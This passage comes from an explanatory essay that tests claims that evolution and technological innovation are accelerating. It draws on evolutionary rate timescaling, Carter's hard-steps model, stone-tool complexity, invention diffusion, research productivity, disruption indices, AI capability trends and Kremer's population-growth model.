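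Sharov and Gordon extended the line of genome growth back to a single unit of DNA and concluded that life began around ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Like Panov, they suggested that it had started elsewhere. But the simplest genomes may have grown much faster than later ones, in which case the early part of the line would be steeper and life could have begun on Earth.

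### Why evolution looks faster over short spans

Direct measurements of change appear to support acceleration. In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compiled rates of change in body size and shape from laboratory studies and the fossil record, and found that the highest rates came from the shortest spans of time. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in changes to DNA and in the formation of new species. Biologists can follow living populations from year to year, whereas the gaps between datable fossils are usually much longer. A graph of these rates against age would therefore show evolution speeding up towards the present.

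Harmon and colleagues doubt that evolution is constantly accelerating. Fossil lineages also show high rates when measured over short spans, no matter how long ago they lived. The rate depends on the length of the span, not on how recent it is.

Measured rates of evolution are lower over longer intervals partly because evolution reverses direction. If a species grows by a tenth and then shrinks back to its original size, a biologist who compares only the first and last sizes records no change. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists such reversals among the proposed causes, and *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* applies the same reasoning to cultural change. In a random walk, where each step is equally likely to go either way, the typical net change grows with the square root of time. Over a span 100 times as long, the net change is typically only ten times as large, so the measured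 rate falls to a tenth even though the process has not changed.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. Suppose a shell widens by one millimetre per million years, and errors always add half a millimetre to the measured difference between an older and a younger specimen.

| Time between specimens (years) | True change (mm) | Measured change (mm) | Measured rate (mm per million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
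| 10 million | 10 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.5001 | 5,001 |

The true rate is the same in every row. The error does not depend on the time span, so dividing it by shorter spans gives higher apparent rates, which follow a hyperbola. An error in the other direction does not cancel this, because over a short span it looks like rapid shrinkage, which is also a high rate of change.

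O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much of the real pattern comes from noise. They split the rates in five published data sets, covering DNA, body size, the formation of species and extinction, into a hyperbolic part, a part that changes steadily with time and a constant. The hyperbolic part was positive in all five sets and dominated over short time spans. They then shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time spans, which should destroy any biological trend. In the largest set, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9 percent of the variation in those data, and models fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 percent of it on average.

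As a control, they simulated 25,000 family trees of species with a constant rate of branching and no errors, and the rates stayed level. With very noisy data, however, their method sometimes found trends in rates that were constant. The shuffled data also did noticeably worse for DNA. Harmon and colleagues report earlier studies that found error alone did not explain the pattern. In one, differences in body size between related populations stayed within narrow limits for up to about a million years and became large only after that. The dispute is about whether noise or biology makes long-term rates look slow, and neither explanation requires evolution to be faster now than in the past.

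A milestone rate is also a ratio, one milestone divided by the length of the interval. Plotted against interval length, such rates would form a perfect hyperbola whatever the events were. Researchers instead plot them against time before the present, so the artefact is slightly different and appears only if intervals are longer further back. The fading of the record and the habits of list makers both help make older intervals longer.

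A fairer comparison uses spans of equal length. O'Meara and Beaulieu mention a study of bird extinctions that averaged the rate over successive 100-year windows and found that the rate was not highest at present. Nobody can do the same for most of the history of life, because older rocks do not preserve such fine detail.

### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in 1983 that leads to evenly spaced steps. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. He knew of nothing connecting the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so it was odd that the two timescales were so similar. If intelligent life normally evolved much faster, people should find themselves on a young Earth. If it normally took far longer than the Sun lasts, most planets would never produce it, and the rare exceptions would tend to produce it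 late. Carter preferred this explanation and concluded that our evolution had required one or two very improbable steps.

The even spacing follows from a few assumptions.

1. There are n steps, which must occur in a fixed order. Each has a small, constant chance per year once the previous one has happened.
2. The chances are so small that even one step would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Most planets fail.
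3. On the few planets where all n steps succeed, no moment is favoured over another. The dates are distributed like n points thrown at random onto a line and then numbered from left to right.
4. On average, such points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts. The expected date of step m is therefore m × t/(n + 1), where t is the length of the habitable period.

Surprisingly, the result does not depend on how hard each step was. The average gap is the same for a step that would normally take a trillion years as for one that would take 20 billion, because both must fit into the time available. Under Korotayev's formula for acceleration, by contrast, the first of four intervals should be about seven times as long as the fourth.

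Carter estimated one or two steps by assuming that the Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun burned steadily. In later climate models, the biosphere lasts only another one to two billion years, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the habitable period. That suggests more steps. With four steps and a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the expected dates are 3.4, 2.3 and 1.1 billion years ago and roughly the present.

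Four commonly chosen steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell and *Homo sapiens*. The oldest firm evidence is about 3.5 billion years old for life, 2.4 billion for this kind of photosynthesis and between 1.65 and 1.05 billion for the eukaryotic cell. Mills and colleagues add animals as a fifth candidate and find an average gap of 840 million years. The longest gap is only two to three times the shortest, so the spacing is much closer to even than to the steeply shrinking intervals in the milestone lists.

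This is weaker support for the model than it seems. Watson points out that the predicted dates vary widely. With four steps, a date could easily be off by a billion years. Researchers also chose the candidate steps with spacing in mind. Robin Hanson and Watson both proposed that hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, and Watson rules out several of the major transitions partly because they are too close together. An author who expects even gaps can reject events that would break them, which is the reverse of the problem with the milestone lists. In the eight publications that Mills and colleagues surveyed, the number of steps ranged from two to ten.

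Watson has since changed the model to allow for the time the Earth took to respond to each innovation. Photosynthesis began to release oxygen perhaps 500 million years before the gas accumulated in the atmosphere, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and the changes that made way for large animals. If these delays total 1.5 billion years and the next hard step could not happen during them, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. One of these is the appearance of humans, which leaves one or two in the distant past. Watson's preferred pair is photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell.

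### Whether the steps were hard

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but they offer other explanations for this. One is that earlier instances may have died out without leaving fossils. For example, an amoeba, *Paulinella*, independently turned captured bacteria into permanent photosynthetic organs about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that eukaryotes had done this only once, over a billion years ago. Only three species of this photosynthetic amoeba are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

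The first success can also prevent a second one, because an established group may occupy the living space or use up the resources that a newcomer would need. Oxygen-producing bacteria changed the atmosphere so much that life probably could not begin again in the same way.

The paper attributes the late dates mainly to a lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history. Oxygen has stayed close to modern levels only for about the last 400 million years. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. Humans and their industry were therefore impossible during the first 91 percent of the Earth's history, however likely intelligence was to evolve.

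Low oxygen convincingly explains part of the delay, which undermines Carter's assumption that nothing held evolution back. It explains the rest less well. The first eukaryotes needed no more than 0.4 percent of today's oxygen, which the atmosphere may have reached hundreds of millions of years before their oldest fossils. Researchers still disagree about whether low oxygen held back animals. Watson sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, and low oxygen rules out only the first fifth of that period.

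Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and Watson accepts that their alternative is defensible. Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two models. If producing oxygen was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres maintained by life should be very rare, but if it was only a matter of time, they should be common on old planets with life.

Neither account contains a rule that makes innovations speed up. In Carter's model, the chance of the next step stays constant, and in the alternative, the dates depend on how long the planet took to change. Rising oxygen opened up new habitats while oxygen-free ones survived, so the range of possible organisms probably grew. But this growth need not shorten each interval by the same fraction.

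### Life in general and the line leading to humans

The milestone lists mostly follow the line leading to humans, and the pace in that line could have increased without any change among beetles, grasses or bacteria. Even for a single lineage, a list of milestones can easily show shrinking intervals without any acceleration. Every species belongs to a small group of close relatives within larger groups of more distant ones, and the larger groups are older. A history of the domestic cat might list the first mammals about 210 million years ago, the common ancestor of living carnivores about 50 million years ago, that of living cats 11 million years ago, that of the small cats in the genus *Felis* 3 million years ago, and domestication 10,000 years ago. The intervals shrink at every step, from about 160 million years to 39, 8 and 3 million, but they are not evidence that cat evolution has sped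 up. An author who traces human ancestry through mammals, primates, apes and hominins gets a similar series for the same reason.

Measurements of a trait at known dates are better evidence. About seven million years ago, the earliest probable members of the human lineage had brains of roughly 360 cubic centimetres. Four million years later, brain size had grown by a quarter, to about 450. Over the next three million years it tripled to about 1,350. Measured rates of evolution depend on the length of the period, but these two periods are similar in length, so that effect cannot explain much of the difference. Brain growth in this lineage almost certainly sped up. But average brain size has not increased over the last 300,000 years, the period that contains nearly half of the milestones on Modis's longer list.

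## Whether human technology has sped up

If average brain size stopped growing some 300,000 years ago, any acceleration since then must have been in what people learned and made. Researchers have measured changes in these by counting the steps in making a tool, the years an invention takes to spread, or the results of a year's research. Only one of the main measures below still uses a list of events, which has thousands of entries.

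### Three million years of stone tools

Stone survives where wood, hide and string rot, so it is the only material that records technology from its beginning. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the different techniques people needed to make a tool. They used a fixed set of 33 techniques, such as striking with a hard hammer, heating the stone so that it flakes better and retouching both faces of an edge. They call these techniques procedural units in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023). The coders read published descriptions of stone tools and used a written codebook to mark each technique as present or absent, without having to decide whether a tool was important.

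The researchers also set a baseline for how complex a tool can be when nobody builds on the work of earlier generations. They based it on chimpanzees and other primates, beginners learning to flake stone, and experiments in which chance decided where the next blow fell. Cracking a nut with a hammer and an anvil takes two units. The baseline tools had one to six units, according to *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024).

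ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology* reports that hominins needed only two to four units until about 1.8 million years ago. The range was four to seven over the next 1.2 million years, and five to 18 after 600,000 years ago. The most complex sequence therefore gained three units in 1.2 million years and eleven in the following 600,000, about seven times the earlier rate. Measured rates tend to be higher over shorter spans, but the two periods are similar enough in length that this can explain little of the increase.

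Uneven sampling could also explain some of the apparent increase. In his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) counted broad tool-making strategies, called modes, at almost 1,200 sites. Only about 60 of the sites are older than roughly 800,000 years, while 910 date from between then and the end of the last ice age. The larger group would probably contain the more extreme cases even if toolmaking had not changed. But the median number of modes per site, which does not rise just because there are more sites, also increased, from three in the oldest group to five in the middle one and eight in the last 12,000 years.

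Paige also tried to date the change of pace. He divided the record into spans of 100,000 years to make the rates comparable, and measured how much each span raised the previous maximum complexity. For procedural units, the change most probably fell between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. For modes, the range covered the entire record, and he could not rule out a steady rate throughout. His model assumed a single change of rate, so it could not test for continuous acceleration. *Game-Changing Innovations* notes that the archaeological record can look exponential or stepwise depending on the timescale and resolution.

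The oldest dates are also the least secure. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, writes that sites very rarely capture the full time range of a technology. The oldest known site of the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flakes, is about 2.9 million years old, but a statistical estimate puts its origin between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. For the later hand-axe tradition, the same kind of estimate adds only about 60,000 years to the age of the oldest find. Correcting both dates lengthens the interval between the two traditions from 1.1 million years to 1.3–1.6 million. The missing sites therefore make early technology appear to have changed faster than it did, so they cannot have created the later acceleration.

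The data set's main weakness is its limited coverage of places and materials. It has no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa, and the longest sequences may turn up only where archaeologists found many pieces. It also stops being a good measure of technology once people put their ingenuity into other things, such as pottery, metalwork and writing, which it leaves out. The site with the most modes, Twin Rivers in Zambia, is about 200,000 years old. Stone tools are good evidence that technology began to develop faster at some point in the last million years, but they cannot show whether it kept accelerating.

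### Culture compared with biology

Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 in the bodies of animals. The artefact measurements include the widths of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the depth of houses dug into the ground, mostly from North America. In both sets, rates look higher over shorter periods, so Perreault fitted a line to each set and compared them over equal lengths of time.

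| Time between measurements | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Cultural change outpaces biological change by a wider margin over longer periods. People can pass on a deliberate improvement to anyone around them, whereas biological evolution depends on chance mutations and new generations. Culture therefore gave one lineage a faster way to change, which supports at least one real acceleration between the biological and human parts of the milestone lists.

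The evidence for acceleration within culture is much weaker. In Perreault's sample, a rate of change ten times as old was typically a little over half as high, whereas on a hyperbola it would be a tenth as high. Perreault attributes at least part of the difference between older and newer rates to the longer gaps between older measurements. Changes in size are also a poor guide to invention, because a pipe stem can become narrower without any discovery. However, archaeologists may mistake very rapid change for the arrival of a different people, and the sample would then leave it out.

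### How quickly inventions spread

Kurzweil's preferred evidence for recent acceleration is the time that inventions took to reach mass use. He plots these times on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on his chart means that they halve at regular intervals. The third column below gives the figures usually reproduced from his data, which are the years each technology took to be used by a quarter of the American population. The last column keeps his end dates but counts from when the public could first buy the technology or receive a regular service.

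| Technology | Kurzweil's start date | Years to a quarter of the population | First sale or regular service | Years from that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878 | 33 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920 | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1939 | 13 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1983 | 13 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 | 1991 | 7 |

Kurzweil's figures fall with each new technology. In the last column only the telephone stands out, and radio spread about as fast as the Web did seventy years later. The two sets of figures differ because Kurzweil's early dates mark a patent or a demonstration, while his dates for the computer and the mobile phone mark products or services that people could buy. Counting from the first call on a handheld mobile phone, in 1973, would give 23 years instead of 13. The Web runs on the Internet, which goes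 back to a network of 1969, and counting from that year would give 29 years instead of seven.

Even with his own dates, adoption times fell by a factor of five in 115 years. They halved about every fifty years, while his general claim would require them to halve every decade. Across the last three entries, they halved about every 13 years, which is much closer to his claim, but three entries are few and all are electronic.

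Whether newer technologies spread faster also depends on the threshold used. Television went from a quarter of American homes to nine tenths in about ten years, while the Internet took about twenty to go from a quarter of Americans to nine tenths of adults. The comparison isn't exact, because a household can share one television, but the older technology spread much faster over this range.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used a much broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries. They estimated how long after its invention each technology first reached each country, based on the shape of the later growth in its use. The lag averaged 45 years across all the technologies, but it was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than ten years for the Internet. Newer technologies generally had shorter lags. This is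 the best evidence that inventions now spread faster, because it does not depend on one rich country or six handpicked products.

Their data end in 2003, however, so they miss the latest adopters of recent technologies, which makes the averages for the newest ones too short. The date of first adoption also doesn't show how much a country goes on to use a technology. In a later study of 25 technologies, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries were closing the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them. Even if people invented one major device every fifty years, each could spread around the world faster than the last, so faster spread doesn't show that invention has sped up.

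### Inventions per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner reported that innovation per person had been falling for more than a century. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. He fitted a bell curve that allowed for population growth. The curve peaked in 1873, and he concluded that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit.

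His result is a rate per person, so the slowdown it shows is not necessarily a slowdown in the total. The table also gives the total, estimated from his fitted curve and rounded population figures.

| Year | World population (billions) | Innovations per billion people per year | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.55 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 23 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9 | 41 |
| 2003 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 35 |

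Between 1873 and 1980, output per person fell by more than 40 percent while total output rose by almost 80 percent. Huebner says that there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but that population grew faster. A milestone list measures only total output, because the intervals between events are not adjusted for population. His data therefore do not contradict the lists before about 1980, but they show a smaller rise than Korotayev's hyperbolic formula, which makes the milestone rate in 1980 about three times as high as in 1873.

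The bias towards recent events cannot explain a decline, because it would raise the latest counts. But if the reference book's compilers gave each decade roughly the same number of pages, the number of entries would stay level and the rate per person would fall as population grew. Huebner suggests that the book may instead overcount recent events, because it includes 37 involving space shuttle missions, many of which were arguably repetitions.

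The supposed limit comes from the bell curve, not directly from the counts. A bell curve must fall towards zero, so the running total under it must approach a ceiling. Huebner compared the bell curve with a model in which each person's output grows exponentially for ever. Ruling out that model leaves many others, including one in which output per person falls to a steady level while total output keeps growing with population.

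Modis replied in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005) that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking percentage of the world population. If most population growth takes place where few people have the schooling or money to invent, dividing the number of innovations by the whole world population makes inventors look less productive than they are. A reviewer quoted in the MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggested that lower demand could explain the apparent decline, because people with rising incomes have fewer unmet needs and turn to personal growth.

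Huebner had anticipated part of Modis's objection by also counting patents granted to Americans per head of population. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 and then recovered to three quarters of its peak by 1999. The recovery continued, and in 2019 the US Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to American residents. That is about 510 per million people, more than Huebner's graph shows for any decade, so his bell curve for patents proved wrong within fifteen years. This does not prove that Americans have become more inventive, since patent law changed a good deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out.

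The same article reports that Huebner's index has a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Murray also worked from reference books, so the agreement makes a mistake by one compiler less likely but does not rule out any bias that historians share. Patent data are also hard to combine with historical lists. *Inventive processes in nature* gives a series of innovations per billion people, but the last two points depend on the assumption that 2 percent of patent applications find a real use. If the true share were 4 percent, both points would double.

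De Vries used Modis's milestones but reached a different result. In *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), he compared their rate with world population over the last two thousand years and found that the two rose together, within the errors of what he called very squishy data. This would mean that total innovation accelerates while innovation per person stays the same. From the Industrial Revolution to the Internet, the list has one milestone for every 1 to 1.8 billion people living for a century. That rate varies by less than a factor of two, which is roughly consistent with a constant rate per person, but it is closer to one breakthrough per century per billion people than to the two in his title.

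A chart from The Economist, reproduced in *Humanity's recent surge* (2011), shows how much of the acceleration population growth alone could explain. If everyone makes an equal amount of history, the twentieth century accounts for over 28 percent of all history since the year 1 but only 5 percent of the time. Korotayev's formula gives it 35 percent of the milestones. De Vries and Huebner disagree about whether output per person stayed level or fell after 1873, and de Vries has too few recent milestones to settle the question.

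### Results per researcher

Most people are not trying to invent anything, so output per unit of effort may be a better measure of how hard invention has become. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists used this measure in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, and output as the percentage growth that followed.

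Bloom and his colleagues' clearest case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. In 2006, de Vries had suggested that rising investment might explain the pace of Moore's law. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. They also found that research productivity had declined in medicine and in work on crop yields.

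The total number of inventions per year can rise while the number per person rises, falls or stays the same. Suppose that over a century the population quadruples, the number of researchers grows twentyfold and the number of useful inventions per year doubles. Annual inventions per person then fall by half, and annual inventions per researcher fall by nine tenths. An author could therefore report growth, a decline or a steep decline, depending on which measure they used.

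Measured research productivity depends heavily on the unit of output. Bloom and his colleagues treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. In 1971 a doubling added about 2,300 transistors to a leading chip, and by 2014 it added several billion, so each researcher's contribution had grown enormously when counted in transistors. Percentages make sense for explaining steady percentage growth, but the economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts. If he is right, research could look less productive in percentages even when each year brings as much improvement as the year before.

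Counts of scientific results have a similar weakness. *Complexity and technological evolution* discusses an early study by Lehman, who counted "outstanding contributions" in eleven academic fields and found exponential growth from the scientific revolution onwards. This growth shows that scholars produced more contributions but, according to the article, not that technology became more complex.

### Less disruptive papers and patents

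The number of inventions could also grow while fewer of them change the direction of their field. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tested this in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), using 45 million papers and 3.9 million American patents. Their index is based on whether later works cite a given paper, its sources or both.

1. A later work that cites the paper but none of its sources scores +1, because the paper seems to have replaced them.
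2. A later work that cites the paper together with its sources scores −1.
3. A later work that cites only the sources scores 0.
4. The index is the average, so it runs from −1 to +1.

If six later works cite only a paper, two cite both the paper and the sources it cites, and two cite only those sources, the paper's disruption index is 0.4. The average index, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. The average fell because the number of other works grew so much, while the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. For a theory about intervals between major innovations, the number of highly disruptive works matters more than the average, and it shows no sign of acceleration or decline.

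Later researchers disputed the decline itself. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded sources automatically scores +1 once anyone cites it. The database often lists no sources for old papers because nobody entered them, so the early averages are too high. Park and his colleagues replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains when they exclude such papers.

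The case against the reported decline in disruptive patents is stronger. In *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?* (2024), Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found that the data left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made patents from around 1980 appear to have few predecessors. They attributed most of the reported decline to this omission and found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980.

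In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev offer a way to reconcile a slowdown since the 1970s with acceleration over the last 40,000 years. They think technology develops in very long cycles, each with a period of basic breakthroughs followed by a period when these are improved and widely distributed. A measure of disruption would decline during the second period even if another cycle were coming. But they derive the cycles from production phases that they chose themselves, and they assume that the phases keep similar proportions in every cycle, so the scheme can fit a slowdown more easily than it can predict one.

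### Computing and AI

Computing has the longest record of rapid measured progress. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of a standard calculation back to clerks working by hand. He estimated that performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Progress was slow until about the Second World War and extremely fast afterwards.

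Kurzweil sees continuous acceleration in this history, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. Nordhaus's series looks more like one sharp break followed by fast exponential growth. More recent prices do not support continuous acceleration either, since Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, doubled about every two and a half years.

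AI systems have improved faster than their chips. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, requiring 80 percent success.

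Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of AI capability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Both results suggest that progress sped up around 2024, but neither shows the doubling time shrinking repeatedly, as it would in hyperbolic growth.

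The two measures have different weaknesses. METR's tasks come largely from software work, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, so equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in usefulness. Progress that looks exponential when measured in hours of work can look linear when measured in points.

Both also follow the performance of one technology, as Nordhaus's prices do. METR's task length could double ten times without adding an entry to a list of major innovations, and a vaccine or new source of energy developed without AI would not change METR's measure. Whether AI counts as a milestone is a separate question.

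## What could make innovation speed up

Innovation can speed up by itself only if each innovation makes later ones come sooner, and the strength of this feedback determines how growth accelerates. Knowledge grows exponentially if a society adds to it each year in proportion to what it already knows, and hyperbolically if the yearly addition is proportional to the square of that amount. A single cause could explain the milestone lists only if it produced the stronger feedback and had operated since the first cells.

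### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that evolution and technology both speed up because they use the results of one stage to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers by hand, then used them to design better ones. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he put this into equations. He assumed that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so knowledge grows exponentially. Adding spending on computing, which also rises exponentially, gave him double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially.

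Neither version reaches infinity at a finite date, so the equations fit Kurzweil's forecasts, in which change stays finite, but not his milestone chart, which follows a hyperbola. The extra acceleration in the faster version comes from a growing computing budget, which Kurzweil assumes instead of deriving it from the feedback, and spending on computing cannot outgrow the whole economy forever.

The other part of his account is about how information is carried. Natural selection takes generations to test a new gene, while people can use their brains to test an idea in an afternoon, and writing lets them start from results that others reached centuries ago. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire adopts Sagan's sequence of genes, brains and writing and dates the start of the three stages to about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago, each a thousand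 times closer to the present than the one before.

The neat ratio depends on starting the age of brains with the first humans. Animals had brains more than 500 million years ago, and with that date the two ratios become roughly 10 and 100,000. LePoire also divides each stage into six steps, each about a third as long as the one before, which puts speech at 1.5 million years ago and fire at 500,000 years ago. He offers this as one possible way to organise the record. Like Schmidhuber's halving scheme, it sets the dates first and then matches events to them.

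A faster carrier explains a sudden change of pace well, such as the one between biological and cultural evolution, but it explains much less about the long stretches between such changes, when the carrier stayed the same.

### Falling costs and friction

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen attributes the feedback to growing efficiency. Competition favours whoever gets more done with less, a tendency that the designer Buckminster Fuller called ephemeralization. The savings free time and money for research, and new ideas take fewer resources to develop, test and pass on. Both effects speed up the search for further efficiency.

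Heylighen compares what is lost as an idea passes from person to person to friction, which stops a row of colliding billiard balls sooner on a rough table than on a smooth one. If half of a technique is lost each time someone passes it on, about 3 percent is left after five handovers, compared with 59 percent if only a tenth is lost each time. With better records, an idea can therefore travel much further, and people can improve it without meeting, as the editors of a Wikipedia article do. Heylighen calls this indirect cooperation stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects.

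His most dramatic figures concern communication. A courier who took a month to deliver a letter transmitted about 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph operator sent 3, and a fibre-optic cable carries billions. He calculates a 100-billion-fold gain in 200 years. But this compares a courier carrying one letter with the best available cable, and a courier carrying 10,000 letters transmitted about 300 bits per second. The delay still fell by a factor of more than ten million, from a month to a fraction of a second.

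Such a trend can end, as it has for the speed of travel. Heylighen notes that a journey around the world took Magellan's ships more than two years, Jules Verne's travellers 80 days and a plane in 1945 two weeks, while a supersonic plane would need less than a day. But Concorde, a supersonic airliner, last flew in 2003, and today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as jets did around 1960.

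Reducing friction also helps less as less of it remains. If researchers spend 30 percent of their time finding and sending information, reducing that time to zero would raise their output by 43 percent, but this would be a one-time gain. Falling friction can keep innovation accelerating only while people find other large sources of friction to reduce. Heylighen does not measure how long that might last, and he says the trends he describes are mostly qualitative.

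### Natural selection and deliberate invention

Kurzweil and Heylighen apply their accounts to living things as well as machines. Heylighen describes evolution as learning by trial and error. Selection removes the variants that fail, so the survivors carry information about what works in their surroundings.

Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak's *The Evolution of Technology Within a Simple Computer Model* (2006) supports the comparison. Their program combined logic circuits at random, kept any that met a need on a list, and reused those circuits as parts of new ones. It produced complicated circuits only after finding simpler useful ones. The biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues had earlier obtained the same result with simulated organisms.

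These experiments show that later innovations depend on earlier ones. For evolution to accelerate, its products must also make evolution itself faster. Sexual reproduction may do this by bringing useful mutations together. In other ways, the line leading to humans slowed down, because natural selection had fewer individuals and fewer generations to act on as the line approached our own species. Some bacteria reproduce every 20 minutes, while a human generation takes about 25 years, and a litre of seawater holds far more bacteria than there were early humans. Inventors face neither restriction, since they can plan ahead and copy from unrelated technologies.

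One law could cover both biological evolution and technology if it claimed only that existing solutions help to produce new ones. Korotayev's fit requires much more, because it uses a single formula with the same constants for cells and steam engines. Neither Kurzweil nor Heylighen explains why the constants should be the same in biology and technology.

### More people, more inventions

Economists have a more precise explanation for why innovation sped up in human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines the old ideas that technology limits population size and that more people make more inventions.

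1. With a fixed amount of land, extra people lower the average income until the population stops growing. Better technology raises the number who can live at that income. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.
2. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
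3. The percentage growth of the population is then proportional to its size, N. Writing this as (dN/dt)/N = N/C, where C is a constant, gives dN/dt = N²/C.
4. It follows that 1/N falls by 1/C every year. It reaches zero at some date t*, so N = C/(t* − t), and the population becomes infinite at t*.

Under exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, the percentage growth rate a is constant. Both equations in the table start with one billion people in 1800 and growth of 0.5 percent a year, so a is 0.005 and C is 200 when N is in billions.

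| Year | dN/dt = aN (billions) | dN/dt = N²/C (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1 | 1 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1950 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1975 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 1990 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 1999 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 2000 | 2.7 | infinite |

Population can reach infinity at a finite date even if its yearly increase is not proportional to exactly the square of its size. Kremer also considers the case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which would fit the decline in measured research productivity. If a third of output goes to land, the population growth rate is then proportional to about N^(2/3) instead of N, and population rises in proportion to 1/(t* − t)^1.5, where t* is the date at which it becomes infinite.

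Over the very long run, Kremer's data support his theory. His table gives a population of 125,000 in one million BCE, growing by 0.0003 percent a year, and three billion in 1960, growing by 2 percent. The fit is much worse within the age of farming. Population grew by an average of 0.08 percent a year from 4000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.06 percent from then until 1500, although there were far more people in the second period. Plague and war may explain part of the shortfall, but his theory implies that the growth rate should have risen several times over.

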